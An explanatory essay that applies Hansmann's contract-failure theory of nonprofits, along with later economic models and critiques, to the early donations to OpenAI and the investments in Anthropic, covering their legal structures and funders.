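# Contract-failure theory and the early funding of OpenAI and Anthropic

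## The two labs, their early funders and the legal forms involved

OpenAI and Anthropic are San Francisco companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models and are best known for their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. Both took early money from rich people who feared what advanced AI might do and wanted to help it turn out well. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and relied on donations. According to OpenAI (2024), it received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The donors got no shares in return. In 2021 and 2022, funders with similar concerns bought stock in Anthropic, which was free to pay its profits to its owners.

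Some early funders backed both labs, which makes their switch from a nonprofit to a company that can distribute profits harder to explain. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, argued in 1980 that donors who cannot check how their money is used prefer a nonprofit, because it may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it. OpenAI fits that account well enough. But Anthropic was hardly easier for outsiders to check in 2021 than OpenAI had been in 2016, and its funders backed it without that restriction. Either they had some other safeguard, or the restriction had mattered less to OpenAI's donors than Hansmann's theory implies.

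### The two labs

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, set out much of OpenAI's early history while ruling on a lawsuit that Musk had brought against the lab. The main events, for both labs, are these:

- December 2015: Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, announces a $30 million grant to OpenAI that brings it a seat on the board.
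- February 2018: Musk resigns from OpenAI's board.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn leads its first funding round.
- April 2022: Anthropic announces a second round, which Sam Bankman-Fried leads.
- August 2024: Musk files the suit against OpenAI that later goes to trial.
- October 2025: OpenAI restructures, and its business becomes a public benefit corporation.
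- May 2026: A jury finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge accepts the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).
- November 2026: Anthropic sells shares to the public and raises $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI's founders had decided that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. By 2017 they doubted that gifts could ever pay for it. In 2019 they set up a capped-profit subsidiary to take investors' money while the nonprofit stayed in control. All the employees moved into the subsidiary, as did "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. Investors could therefore buy into a company that held what donors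 to the nonprofit had paid for.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 kept a nonprofit above the business. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The change removed the caps on profit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported, and everyone with a stake now holds ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stakes at the time at 26 percent for the Foundation, about 27 percent for Microsoft and 47 percent for employees and other investors. The Foundation still appoints the directors of the business and can replace them.

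OpenAI's nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion on paper, more than any other American charity has in assets. These figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The gifts that first funded OpenAI amount to roughly a thousandth of that sum.

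Anthropic's legal history is simpler than OpenAI's. Its founders, who had worked at OpenAI and worried about safety, set it up from the start as a for-profit public benefit corporation. They also designed a trust to hold power over the company's board, with trustees who own no stake in the profits. Because of this trust, Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) classes Anthropic as a "nonprofit enterprise", alongside the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture seller IKEA. The label suits their study of businesses that outside shareholders do not control, but it would mislead here because Anthropic has shareholders who can profit from it, and the company published its description of the trust only in September 2023, after both of its early funding rounds.

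Those shareholders have done very well. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for its stock market debut on November 19, 2026, and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

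### The funders

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI at its founding and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that researches causes and recommends where its backers' money should go. Most of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy committed $10 million a year to OpenAI for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and has funded research on the dangers of AI since before OpenAI existed. Sam Bankman-Fried owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, both of which collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

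Effective altruism is a movement that dates from around 2010. Its followers try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and then to act on the answer. Many of them came to rank the risks of advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems, alongside global poverty and the treatment of farm animals.

Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all had ties to this movement. Musk shared its fear of AI but did not belong to it, and neither did many of OpenAI's other donors. By OpenAI's account, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld his money in 2017. The following February, OpenAI (2018) thanked its new donors, including Gabe Newell, who heads the video game company Valve.

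Tallinn is on that same list of new donors, three years before he led the first investment in Anthropic, which Moskovitz joined. Evidence at the 2026 trial showed that OpenAI's major donors in 2018 also included Good Ventures and Bankman-Fried's Alameda Research, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*. (The Good Ventures money was presumably an instalment of the Open Philanthropy grant, not a further gift.) Three of these funders, or organisations they paid for, gave to OpenAI's nonprofit and later invested in Anthropic, so the funders can't be divided into one group that preferred charities and another that preferred companies.

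### Gifts and investments

A donor gives up the money permanently. The donor can attach conditions, if the charity accepts them at the time of the gift, and can refuse to give again, but has no claim on what the charity later earns or owns. An investor buys a share of future profits, which can be resold and often comes with a vote.

OpenAI has received both donations and investment. In March 2019, when the press reported on the new capped-profit company, Musk asked Altman to make it explicit that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI". This was true, because the roughly $38 million he had given bought him no part of it. Four months later, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the same company and received, among other things, rights to up to $20 billion in profits, as Gonzalez Rogers recounts.

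A donor needs to trust a lab more than an investor does. If OpenAI made large profits but abandoned its mission, Microsoft would still have its return, while a donor who gave only to support the mission would have nothing. An investor who also cares about the mission falls in between, because a company that disappoints on safety may still pay a return, which the investor can then give to something else. This is at least one reason why Anthropic's investors might have asked for less reassurance than they would have wanted before donating.

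The distinction between donors and investors is not perfectly clear. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was a gift, but it came with a board seat, which large investors often ask for.

### What a tax-exempt charity is

Becoming a nonprofit charity in the United States takes two legal steps, which people often confuse. A group first sets up a nonprofit corporation under state law, then asks the federal tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, to recognise it as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The corporation must pursue purposes listed in the code, such as charity, education or science. None of its net earnings may go to insiders, which is the nondistribution constraint in federal tax law. If it closes, its assets must go to other charitable uses. It must also file a public annual return. In exchange, it pays no tax on most of its income, and donors can deduct their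 gifts from their taxable income.

A charity can legally charge for its services, save a surplus, and pay high salaries if they are reasonable for the work. It can also own a company that pays profits to outside investors, which is how OpenAI could add the capped-profit company in 2019 while remaining a charity. Donors therefore can't assume that nobody will get rich at an organization because it is a nonprofit.

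### Fiscal sponsors and donor-advised funds

OpenAI existed for some time before the Internal Revenue Service recognised it as tax-exempt, and anyone who donated to it directly in those months would have had trouble claiming a deduction. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts gifts for a project that is not yet tax-exempt. The donor can deduct the gift, and the sponsor owns the money, is responsible for its charitable use, and passes it to the project as a grant. OpenAI's sponsor was YC.org, a charity connected with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran at the time. OpenAI told Musk to send his first contributions there, and YC.org assured him beforehand that it would be able to grant the money to OpenAI.

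Once OpenAI had its tax exemption, Musk gave through donor-advised funds at the charitable arms of the investment firms Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor contributes money or shares and takes the whole tax deduction that year, even if the money stays in the account for a decade. The sponsoring charity owns the contribution once it is made. The donor can recommend grants, and the charity nearly always makes them, but it has no legal duty to.

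The paperwork included notice to Musk that he would no longer control the assets. But neither side in the lawsuit could point to a case in which YC.org or one of the funds had failed to pass his money to OpenAI when he asked.

These indirect routes had two consequences. First, they obscure who gave. The trial evidence lists Fidelity Charitable among OpenAI's major donors for 2018, which identifies the charity that held the account but not the person who recommended the grant. Second, they allowed OpenAI's lawyers to argue that Musk had given his money to YC.org and to the funds, not to OpenAI, and so had cut any legal tie he might have had to its use. Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case on that ground, and it went to trial.

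### What a public benefit corporation is

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that can pay dividends to its shareholders, and donors get no tax deduction for giving it money. Unlike an ordinary company, it must state a public benefit in its charter, and its directors must consider that benefit. Both labs are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit.

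In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the purpose of a public benefit charter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to own a public forum, rejecting his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. A public benefit charter is intended to let directors reject such an offer.

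Whether it does much beyond that is less clear. A duty to "balance" interests does not fix a weight for any of them, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's filings leave the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. OpenAI describes its own public benefit corporation as "required to advance its stated mission", which sounds firmer than a duty to balance the mission against other things. Under the Delaware statute, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing, so the public that the charter says the company should benefit cannot.

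A charity may not pay its profits to the people who control it, but a public benefit corporation may, as long as its directors have weighed the public benefit. OpenAI's donors had the protection of the stronger rule when they gave, while Anthropic's early funders accepted the weaker one. Did the nonprofit form reassure OpenAI's donors, or did they give for other reasons? If it did reassure them, did the reassurance last once there were billions of dollars to be made?

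## Hansmann's theory: why donors who cannot check results choose a nonprofit

Hansmann set out his theory in "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise," a 1980 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He wanted to explain why nonprofits run nearly all famine relief and many hospitals but almost no factories or farms. Hwang and Lund still call his answer the leading economic theory of nonprofits, though they consider it incomplete.

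### When an ordinary contract fails

Hansmann's starting point was that a market disciplines sellers when buyers can, without much cost or effort, compare products and prices before paying, agree with the seller on exactly what is for sale, and afterwards check that they got it and get redress if they didn't. Someone buying a washing machine can do all of this, including getting a refund or a repair if the machine doesn't work. A shop that sells bad machines at high prices will lose its customers, so nobody needs to restrict what the owners do with their profits.

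The arrangement can fail if the buyer lacks even one of these abilities. A patient who needs emergency care can't shop around. A family choosing a nursing home can compare prices, but would struggle to define kind and attentive care in a contract. A person who pays for food to reach a village abroad can compare relief agencies and agree on a quantity, but won't be there to see whether the food arrives. In each case the seller can charge for good work and deliver bad work. Sensible buyers expect this and pay less or stay away, which hurts honest sellers too.

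Hansmann called this situation contract failure. The name is a little misleading, because the contract itself may be valid. The buyer lacks a practical way to police it.

Hansmann applied the idea to gifts by treating donors as buyers. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann 1981), a follow-up that briefly restates the theory, uses the American Red Cross as an example. People donate on the understanding that its directors will spend the money on disaster victims, not however they like. In effect, the donor is buying disaster relief for somebody else and would like to know that it was delivered.

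### What the nondistribution constraint forbids

The nondistribution constraint bars an organisation from paying its net earnings to the people who control it, such as its directors, officers or members. Hansmann treated this constraint as the defining feature of a nonprofit. A nonprofit may still save a surplus for its purposes and pay reasonable salaries, even to the people in charge. It may also pay a reasonable price for capital, so a director who lends it money can collect fair interest. But it may not issue ordinary shares, because a share gives its owner both a say in control and a claim on profits.

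For most American nonprofits, the rule comes from the law of the state where they incorporate. Some foundations are charitable trusts instead, and trust law imposes the same prohibition.

The constraint bars a nonprofit's managers from taking home what they save by skimping, but it doesn't help donors see how their money is spent. The managers of a relief agency could still buy half the food they promised, and donors would be no more likely to notice. In 1980, Hansmann claimed that such managers keep the ability to cheat but lose the incentive. A year later, he wrote more cautiously that they have less opportunity and less incentive than the managers of a for-profit firm. The two claims are compatible because a nonprofit's managers can skimp just as easily but would find it harder to keep the proceeds.

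Hansmann described the nonprofit's charter as a second, broader contract. A donor can't enforce a promise to deliver a set amount of food to a particular village, so the organisation makes a broader promise to devote all its income to its purposes. This is presumably easier to police, since a dividend to a director is more likely to show up in the accounts than a missing sack of food in a distant village.

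A nonprofit's charter therefore restrains its managers for the benefit of its patrons, meaning the donors or customers who supply its income, whereas a company's charter mainly protects shareholders from managers and from one another. Hansmann thought legislators often missed this difference and copied company law where it did not fit.

### Who pays and who controls

Hansmann sorted nonprofits by where their money comes from and by who runs them. A donative nonprofit lives mainly on gifts, and a commercial nonprofit mainly on sales. If the patrons control the organisation, he called it mutual. If they don't, he called it entrepreneurial. Combining the two distinctions gives four types, with these among his examples:

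| | Mutual: patrons control it | Entrepreneurial: patrons do not control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Donative: lives on gifts** | Common Cause, National Audubon Society, political clubs | CARE, March of Dimes, art museums |
| **Commercial: lives on sales** | American Automobile Association, Consumers Union, country clubs | National Geographic Society, community hospitals, nursing homes |

These are the ends of two scales, and many organisations fall in between. A university, for example, takes both gifts and fees, and its alumni may elect some of its trustees while the board picks the rest.

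Members of a mutual nonprofit have a safeguard besides the nondistribution constraint, because they can vote for different directors if they suspect the managers. Donors to an entrepreneurial nonprofit can only stop giving, which does not recover the money they have already given, so they depend more heavily on the constraint. OpenAI's nonprofit began as a donative organisation, and giving to it did not by itself bring a vote. But Musk co-chaired it and Open Philanthropy later got a board seat, so its largest funders had more influence than an ordinary donor to a charity such as CARE.

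### Famine relief, radio and foundations

CARE, an American charity that sends food and other aid abroad, was Hansmann's clearest case. Suppose a for-profit rival offers to give a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for every ten dollars it receives. The person who pays never meets the children, who don't know what anyone paid for and can't complain if they get less. The owners could send fifty pounds, or nothing, and keep the difference. Hansmann thought this largely explained why almost all such relief comes from nonprofits.

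When a radio station depends on gifts from its listeners, they hear the programmes every day and can judge how good they are, so distance is not the problem. But they can't tell whether the station needs another gift or what the money would pay for. The station sounds the same after a listener sends fifty dollars as it did before. If an owner could keep the station's surplus, her money might simply add to it, and she couldn't tell by listening.

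Radio is what economists call a public good, because serving many people costs little more than serving one and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay. People therefore tend to wait for others to pay. Hansmann's point is that those who are willing to pay anyway still need some assurance that their money will buy more of the good. He also considered scientific research a public good. AI research may pose a further problem, because outsiders can't easily judge the results.

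The theory also explains private foundations, which usually hold one person's or one family's fortune and give it away over many years. The founder is paying others to choose good causes, and much of the choosing may happen after the founder has died and can no longer compare, complain or withdraw. If the people running the foundation could keep whatever they didn't give away, they would have an incentive to give away very little. The nondistribution constraint removes that incentive, though it can't make them choose well.

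When a foundation gives to an operating charity, as Good Ventures did to OpenAI, both organisations are under the same constraint. Moskovitz and Tuna could watch over their own foundation, however, so if the constraint reassured them at all, it was presumably because it applied to OpenAI.

### How strong the theory is for donors and for customers

Hansmann thought contract failure was far more severe for donors than for customers. A donor to famine relief can't check the results the way a parent paying for day care can by seeing the child every evening. One critic, Professor Permut, read Hansmann as claiming that customers of nursing homes and summer camps cared mainly about legal form. Hansmann replied in *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise* that he had never meant that. About five in six private nursing homes were for-profit at the time, as were 73 percent of sporting and recreational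 camps. Contract failure was real but moderate in those businesses, so nonprofits and for-profits both survived. Nonprofits were almost entirely absent from the trade in cucumbers and machine screws, where contract failure hardly arises.

Permut had telephoned people around New Haven, Connecticut, and asked whether a nonprofit would treat them more fairly and honestly than a for-profit firm. Forty-two percent said yes, 12 percent said no, and 44 percent said they didn't know or answered "not necessarily." Hansmann took these answers as strong support for his theory, though he admitted that he would probably have answered "not necessarily" himself. Only 28 percent said they would care whether a nursing home was nonprofit or for-profit, and most respondents thought Yale University was a for-profit business.

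We can't learn much about donors from any of this. In the survey, a rather random set of residents gave their views on services they might buy, so it measured beliefs rather than how nonprofits behave. Hansmann's own evidence was mostly the pattern of which industries nonprofits operate in, and he called his method "casual empiricism". The pattern is striking for donations, since for-profit relief agencies are virtually unheard of. It shows that donors behave as if they trust nonprofits more, but they could do so even if that trust were misplaced. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy.

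### What the nonprofit form costs

Hansmann did not think the nonprofit form was cheap or especially reliable. Managers who can't take dividends can still take high salaries, comfortable offices and other perks, and it is hard to tell reasonable pay from disguised profit. He wrote that the authorities often enforced the ban on distributing profits poorly and that in many cases the law did not define it well, so managers often found ways to profit at the organisation's expense.

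The constraint also weakens some useful incentives. Owners look for waste to cut because they keep the savings. A nonprofit manager has less reason to cut waste, respond to what customers want, or expand when demand grows. If twice as many families want places at a nonprofit nursery, for example, nobody there would profit from opening a second one.

Nonprofits also have a harder time raising capital. A company that needs a lot of money quickly can sell shares, and it doesn't have to pay shareholders until it has profits to distribute. A nonprofit can't sell shares, so it has to rely on gifts, loans and saved surpluses. Loans are a poor way to pay for risky research because lenders want repayment on a schedule, whether or not the project has worked. In *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, Hansmann argued that the best reason for the exemption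 is that it makes up for these constraints on raising capital.

In *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, Shaviro (1997) complicated the theory by observing that the nonprofit form also stops capital from leaving the charitable sector. If John and Catherine MacArthur had put their fortune into the car industry, it would have moved elsewhere once car-making became less profitable. Because they left it to a foundation, it will stay in the charitable sector indefinitely. Shaviro meant this as a criticism, because the money may be stuck where society no longer needs it most, but a donor with a long-term purpose might see it as an advantage.

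Because of these costs, Hansmann expected the nonprofit form to have an advantage only where contract failure is fairly severe. His theory does not settle which form is better when donors can't check an activity's results and the activity also needs enormous amounts of capital. The difficulty of checking favours a nonprofit, while the need for capital favours a company that can sell shares. By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed the lab needed more money than gifts could supply.

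### Glaeser and Shleifer's model

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) put Hansmann's verbal argument into mathematical form. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* argues that even a completely selfish founder might choose a legal form that bars founders from taking the profits, because customers and donors will pay more to someone who has less to gain by cheating them.

In the basic model, a founder first chooses between a for-profit and a nonprofit firm. The founder then sells one unit of a product at a price P and decides on its quality, q, only after the customer has paid. The customer can't sue over poor quality because a court can't measure it. For example, a school might take the year's fees and then hire cheaper, less competent teachers. The model differs slightly from Hansmann's theory, which emphasizes what patrons can observe. In the model, parents may see that the teaching has got worse and still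 be unable to prove it to a judge.

Let k(q) be the cost of producing quality q, with each further improvement costing more than the one before. Falling short of the ideal quality, q*, also costs the founder b for each unit of shortfall. This cost is not in cash. It may be a worse reputation, or the discomfort of having let people down. A for-profit founder keeps the profit as income and ends up with:

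P − k(q) − b(q* − q)

A nonprofit founder can take the surplus only as perquisites, such as longer holidays, better offices and lighter work. These are worth a fraction d of the same amount in cash, where d is less than 1, so a nonprofit founder ends up with:

d[P − k(q)] − b(q* − q)

The for-profit founder improves quality until the next unit would cost b to produce. The nonprofit founder continues until the next unit would cost b/d, which is more. If d is a quarter, b/d is four times b. Both founders have the same conscience and care equally about their reputation, but the money saved by stopping earlier is worth less to the nonprofit founder.

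Customers foresee all this and pay the nonprofit a higher price. The founder therefore weighs the extra revenue from the commitment to better quality against the loss from taking profits as perquisites, which is a share (1 − d) of those profits. If customers care a lot about quality that no court can measure, the founder can do better with a nonprofit. The loss grows as the business becomes more profitable, which makes the for-profit form more attractive. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

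They allowed that a founder's known character might substitute for the legal form. They supposed that Mother Teresa could have run a for-profit firm and still convinced everyone that she would look after the poor. Funders who know a founder well may therefore need the constraint less than strangers do.

### Adding a donor to the model

The second part of the paper adds a donor who wants better quality but can't write a contract for it. The donor makes a general gift before the founder decides on quality. In a for-profit firm the gift doesn't raise quality, because the founder keeps the money and still stops improving quality when the next unit would cost b.

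A gift to a nonprofit does some good by raising quality, even though it doesn't buy any particular improvement. Glaeser and Shleifer now assume that each extra dollar of perquisites, such as a nicer office, is worth less to the founder than the last. A gift makes the organisation richer, so the founder has less use for the money that skimping on quality would save and is less tempted to skimp.

In the model, the same mechanism makes gifts to a nonprofit fall by a dollar for every dollar of income it gets from elsewhere. The founder's incentives are already soft, so a further gift would do less to change them. Glaeser and Shleifer gave the example of City Year, a national service organisation that struggled to find private donors, evidently because it already had a lot of public money.

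Glaeser and Shleifer recognized other protections besides the nonprofit form. A board made up of donors, or of people who don't want perks, can restrain the managers. A firm may also protect its reputation for quality, and customers who feel cheated can go to a competitor. But once donors have given money, they can't take it back or switch to another supplier, so reputation and competition protect them less well than customers. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore thought that reliance on donations was probably the most important reason for choosing the nonprofit form.

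Glaeser and Shleifer gave good reasons to think that the tax deduction alone does not explain why donors generally prefer nonprofits. They argued that nonprofits such as the Sierra Club existed long before the United States had an income tax, that volunteers give time they can't deduct, and that most donors get little tax benefit. In 1994, they noted, 55 percent of donors came from households with incomes below $40,000, although households with incomes over $100,000 gave half of the money. These reasons are weaker for OpenAI, whose large donors were rich and used vehicles designed to secure the deduction.

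### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and reduces the model to one decision, whether to cheat. Suppose a manager can save an amount s by skimping on what donors paid for, and can enjoy a fraction d of the saving. Let c be the dollar value of the harm that cheating does to the manager's conscience or reputation. The manager cheats when d × s is greater than c.

| Manager | Saving from skimping (s) | Fraction enjoyed (d) | Gain to the manager (d × s) | Cost of cheating (c) | Result |
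|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a small firm | $4 million | 1 | $4 million | $2 million | Cheats |
| Manager of a small nonprofit | $4 million | 0.25 | $1 million | $2 million | Does not cheat |
| Manager of a very large nonprofit | $4 billion | 0.25 | $1 billion | $500 million | Cheats |

With $4 million at stake, the owner gains all of it by cheating and loses $2 million, so the owner cheats. The nonprofit manager would gain only $1 million and lose the same $2 million, so the manager stays honest. A donor who can't see inside either organisation is therefore right to prefer the nonprofit, as Hansmann described.

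At $4 billion, the constraint still takes away three quarters of the gain, and cheating costs the manager 250 times as much as before. The manager still comes out ahead by cheating because the saving has grown a thousandfold.

In general, a manager resists temptation until s exceeds c/d. With d at 0.25, the nonprofit form makes a manager resist four times the temptation that an owner with the same scruples would. The manager therefore resists savings of up to $8 million in the small case and $2 billion in the large one. The form protects donors only up to that limit, and a donor who gives while an organisation is small may have no idea how large the temptation will become.

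The outcome at $4 billion depends on d staying at 0.25, which is doubtful because it is hard to see how anyone could enjoy a billion dollars' worth of offices and holidays. If d fell below one eighth, the manager would gain less than $500 million and would stay honest. So the constraint might hold up rather well at a very large nonprofit, as long as perquisites were the only way to enjoy the money.

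If the people in charge can convert the nonprofit into a company and take shares in it, d moves back towards 1, and they face nearly the same temptation as an owner. Glaeser and Shleifer wrote that the commitment is worth something only if the founder can't collect the money, convert the firm and pocket the profits. Some nonprofit hospitals had already converted, and some abuses had occurred. But American law restricted what a converted firm could do with its profits, and in 2001 Glaeser and Shleifer judged the commitment "pretty credible".

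## Whether the ban on distributing profits makes an organisation trustworthy

Glaeser and Shleifer's argument works only if managers who can't take profits in cash have much less reason to cheat. Some of Hansmann's critics deny that they do. Others think it hardly matters, because patrons take little notice of an organisation's legal form or because something else keeps nonprofits honest. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and nursing homes, which get their income from fees, so only part of it applies to people who gave money to an AI lab.

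### Donors and customers

Hansmann treated donors and customers alike, as patrons who can't check what they are paying for. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, thought this confused two problems. A parent who pays for a nursery place can see that the child has one, and has trouble only in judging how good the care is. A donor to CARE may know that it feeds hungry people but not whether her gift led it to feed anyone extra. Ellman called this the problem of monitoring marginal impact, meaning the difference that one gift makes. Customers rarely have this problem, because they receive the specific thing they paid for.

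Ellman therefore wanted to limit contract-failure theory to donors. Customers who set up a nonprofit for themselves, such as the members of a club, mostly need control over it, and he thought votes would protect them better than strict rules about money. On this view, Hansmann's theory no longer covers nurseries and nursing homes, but it still covers OpenAI's nonprofit, which relied on donations.

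Like Glaeser and Shleifer later, he thought a gift does more good at a nonprofit, where nobody can simply keep it. He took the argument from the economist Estelle James. A nonprofit's managers may spend the gift on producing the wrong thing, but James thought donors would still prefer that to nothing.

The ban on distributing profits, together with rules against self-dealing, fully solves the donor's problem only if three conditions hold. The donor must not mind which lawful use the money goes to, must prefer any lawful use to any forbidden one, and must be able to detect violations and enforce the rules.

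A nonprofit can easily spend a gift as the donor asked without helping the people it was meant for. Suppose a donor gives a university money for students in financial need. The university spends the gift on those students, but moves the same amount of its own money from financial aid to research (on nonprofit corporations, in Ellman's example). The donor can see students receiving aid, but they receive no more in total than they would have without the gift.

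AI labs raise a worse difficulty, which Ellman had no reason to consider. Most donors to a charity would rather see their money go to any of its programmes than to a director. But a donor who gives because advanced AI might be catastrophic could reasonably think that a lawful, well-run project to build it faster was worse than embezzlement, which would at least not endanger anyone. The ban on distributing profits guards against directors taking the money, which was probably not what OpenAI's donors feared most.

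Ellman thought that making a charity obey the rules would cost more than most donors would find worthwhile. Most states give the job to their attorney general, but Ellman added that they often underfund it.

Very large donors may escape much of this. Someone who pays for an entire building or a new programme can be fairly confident that it would not exist otherwise, and professional grantmakers often write their own rules into their agreements. Musk and Open Philanthropy together supplied roughly half of OpenAI's donations. Each could be fairly sure that the lab would have been smaller without the money, and each could bargain, so Ellman's version of the theory fits OpenAI's smaller donors best.

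Ellman also gave an explanation for strict rules that does not depend on monitoring. People are especially outraged when a Salvation Army Santa Claus steals, and even if they could see exactly what each gift achieved, many would object to managers paying themselves dividends out of gifts. Founders may accept a ban on such payments because it helps them raise money from these people. He compared the nonprofit label to the word "prime" on beef, which would become useless if shops could put it on lesser meat, even with an honest disclosure elsewhere on the package.

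### Managers who gain without taking the money

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* rejects Hansmann's account altogether. It argues that managers want leisure as well as income. Doing a job badly saves effort as well as money, so a nonprofit manager who can't pocket the money still gains free time. The paper concludes that managers of both nonprofit and for-profit organisations will cheat.

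The worked example of the small nonprofit left this gain out. There, a manager cheated when d × s, the part of the savings that the manager could enjoy, was greater than c, the cost to conscience or reputation. Let e be the value of the effort saved. The nondistribution constraint doesn't reduce e, since anyone can go home early. A nonprofit manager now cheats when

d × s + e > c

and an owner, who enjoys all of the savings, cheats when

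s + e > c

With s at $4 million and d at 0.25, as before, these are the scruples each needs in order to stay honest:

| Value of the effort saved (e) | Nonprofit manager stays honest if c is at least | Owner stays honest if c is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | $4 million |
| $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| $6 million | $7 million | $10 million |

The original nonprofit manager, with c at $2 million, was honest when effort didn't count, but cheats if the effort saved is worth $1.5 million, so the objection is a serious one. But the gap between the two columns stays at $3 million however large e becomes. A manager whose scruples fall inside that gap will be honest at a nonprofit but cheat as an owner. The claim that legal form makes no difference holds only for managers outside the gap.

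In Glaeser and Shleifer's fuller model, where b stands for a founder's conscience and reputation, the nonprofit form raises the point at which the founder stops improving quality from b to b/d. If b is zero, b/d is also zero, so the form can strengthen the effect of scruples a founder already has but can't create them.

The variable e can stand for any gain from neglecting the donors' purpose that doesn't pass through the accounts, such as leisure or the fame of building a powerful system first. Leisure is probably the wrong gain to worry about at an AI lab. The fame might matter a great deal even to people who don't want more time off, and the nonprofit form does nothing to reduce it.

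The article also discusses which founders would choose nonprofit status. For this status to signal good character, it should cost untrustworthy founders more than trustworthy ones. It may well cost them less, because an inefficient and untrustworthy provider would make little profit anyway.

This is a good objection to the idea that nonprofit status reveals a founder's character. It has less force against Glaeser and Shleifer, who treated the status as a commitment that changes what any founder gains by cheating. But founders who expect to later convert their nonprofit into a company give up very little. OpenAI's donors in 2015 could hardly have known how difficult a conversion would be.

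The article's reasoning about price also doesn't carry over to donors, because gifts have no market price. Customers know the price even when they can't judge the quality, and the article argues that the market price will fall until no provider, nonprofit or otherwise, can afford to offer anything but the worst quality. Something similar could happen if donors expected the worst and gave less, but a donor who cares about the cause may give anyway.

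### Nonprofits whose customers can judge the product

Hwang and Lund start from businesses that Hansmann's theory doesn't seem to explain. A foundation owns 99.9 percent of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and a charitable trust controls the chocolate company Hershey, even though customers can easily judge chocolate. In 1980 Hansmann gave reasons why nonprofit drug companies did not exist, but several now do, including Civica, which makes generic medicines. In later work with Steen Thomsen, Hansmann accepted that foundation-owned Danish companies mostly don't sell things that are unusually hard to judge.

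There are exceptions in the other direction too. Hwang and Lund point out in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), a short summary of their argument, that most dental practices are for-profit even though patients can't easily tell good dentistry from bad.

Hwang and Lund argue that a shared purpose can perform much of the role that shareholders have elsewhere. It helps managers decide what to do when aims conflict, gives employees a reason to work hard without owning shares, and gives staff and customers a standard by which to criticise managers. The clothing company Patagonia, for example, is expanding its repair and second-hand services although it knows that these will reduce sales of new clothes. The nondistribution constraint still helps, because people are more likely to believe in a purpose if an organisation gives up profits for it. Hwang and Lund therefore think nonprofits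 start with an advantage.

Part of their evidence is that about 0.9 percent of for-profit American hospitals close in an average year, compared with about 0.2 percent of nonprofit ones. This doesn't show that nonprofit hospitals treat patients better, since one that treats them badly might survive because it has no shareholders to close it.

Hwang and Lund also suggest that a sense of purpose can reduce what an organisation spends on pay. *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?* (Malani and David, 2008) summarises a study by Leete that compared the wages of 1.4 million workers in industries with both nonprofit and for-profit employers. Nonprofit workers earned more in half of the industries and less in the other half. If a sense of purpose makes people accept lower wages, it apparently doesn't do so in every industry.

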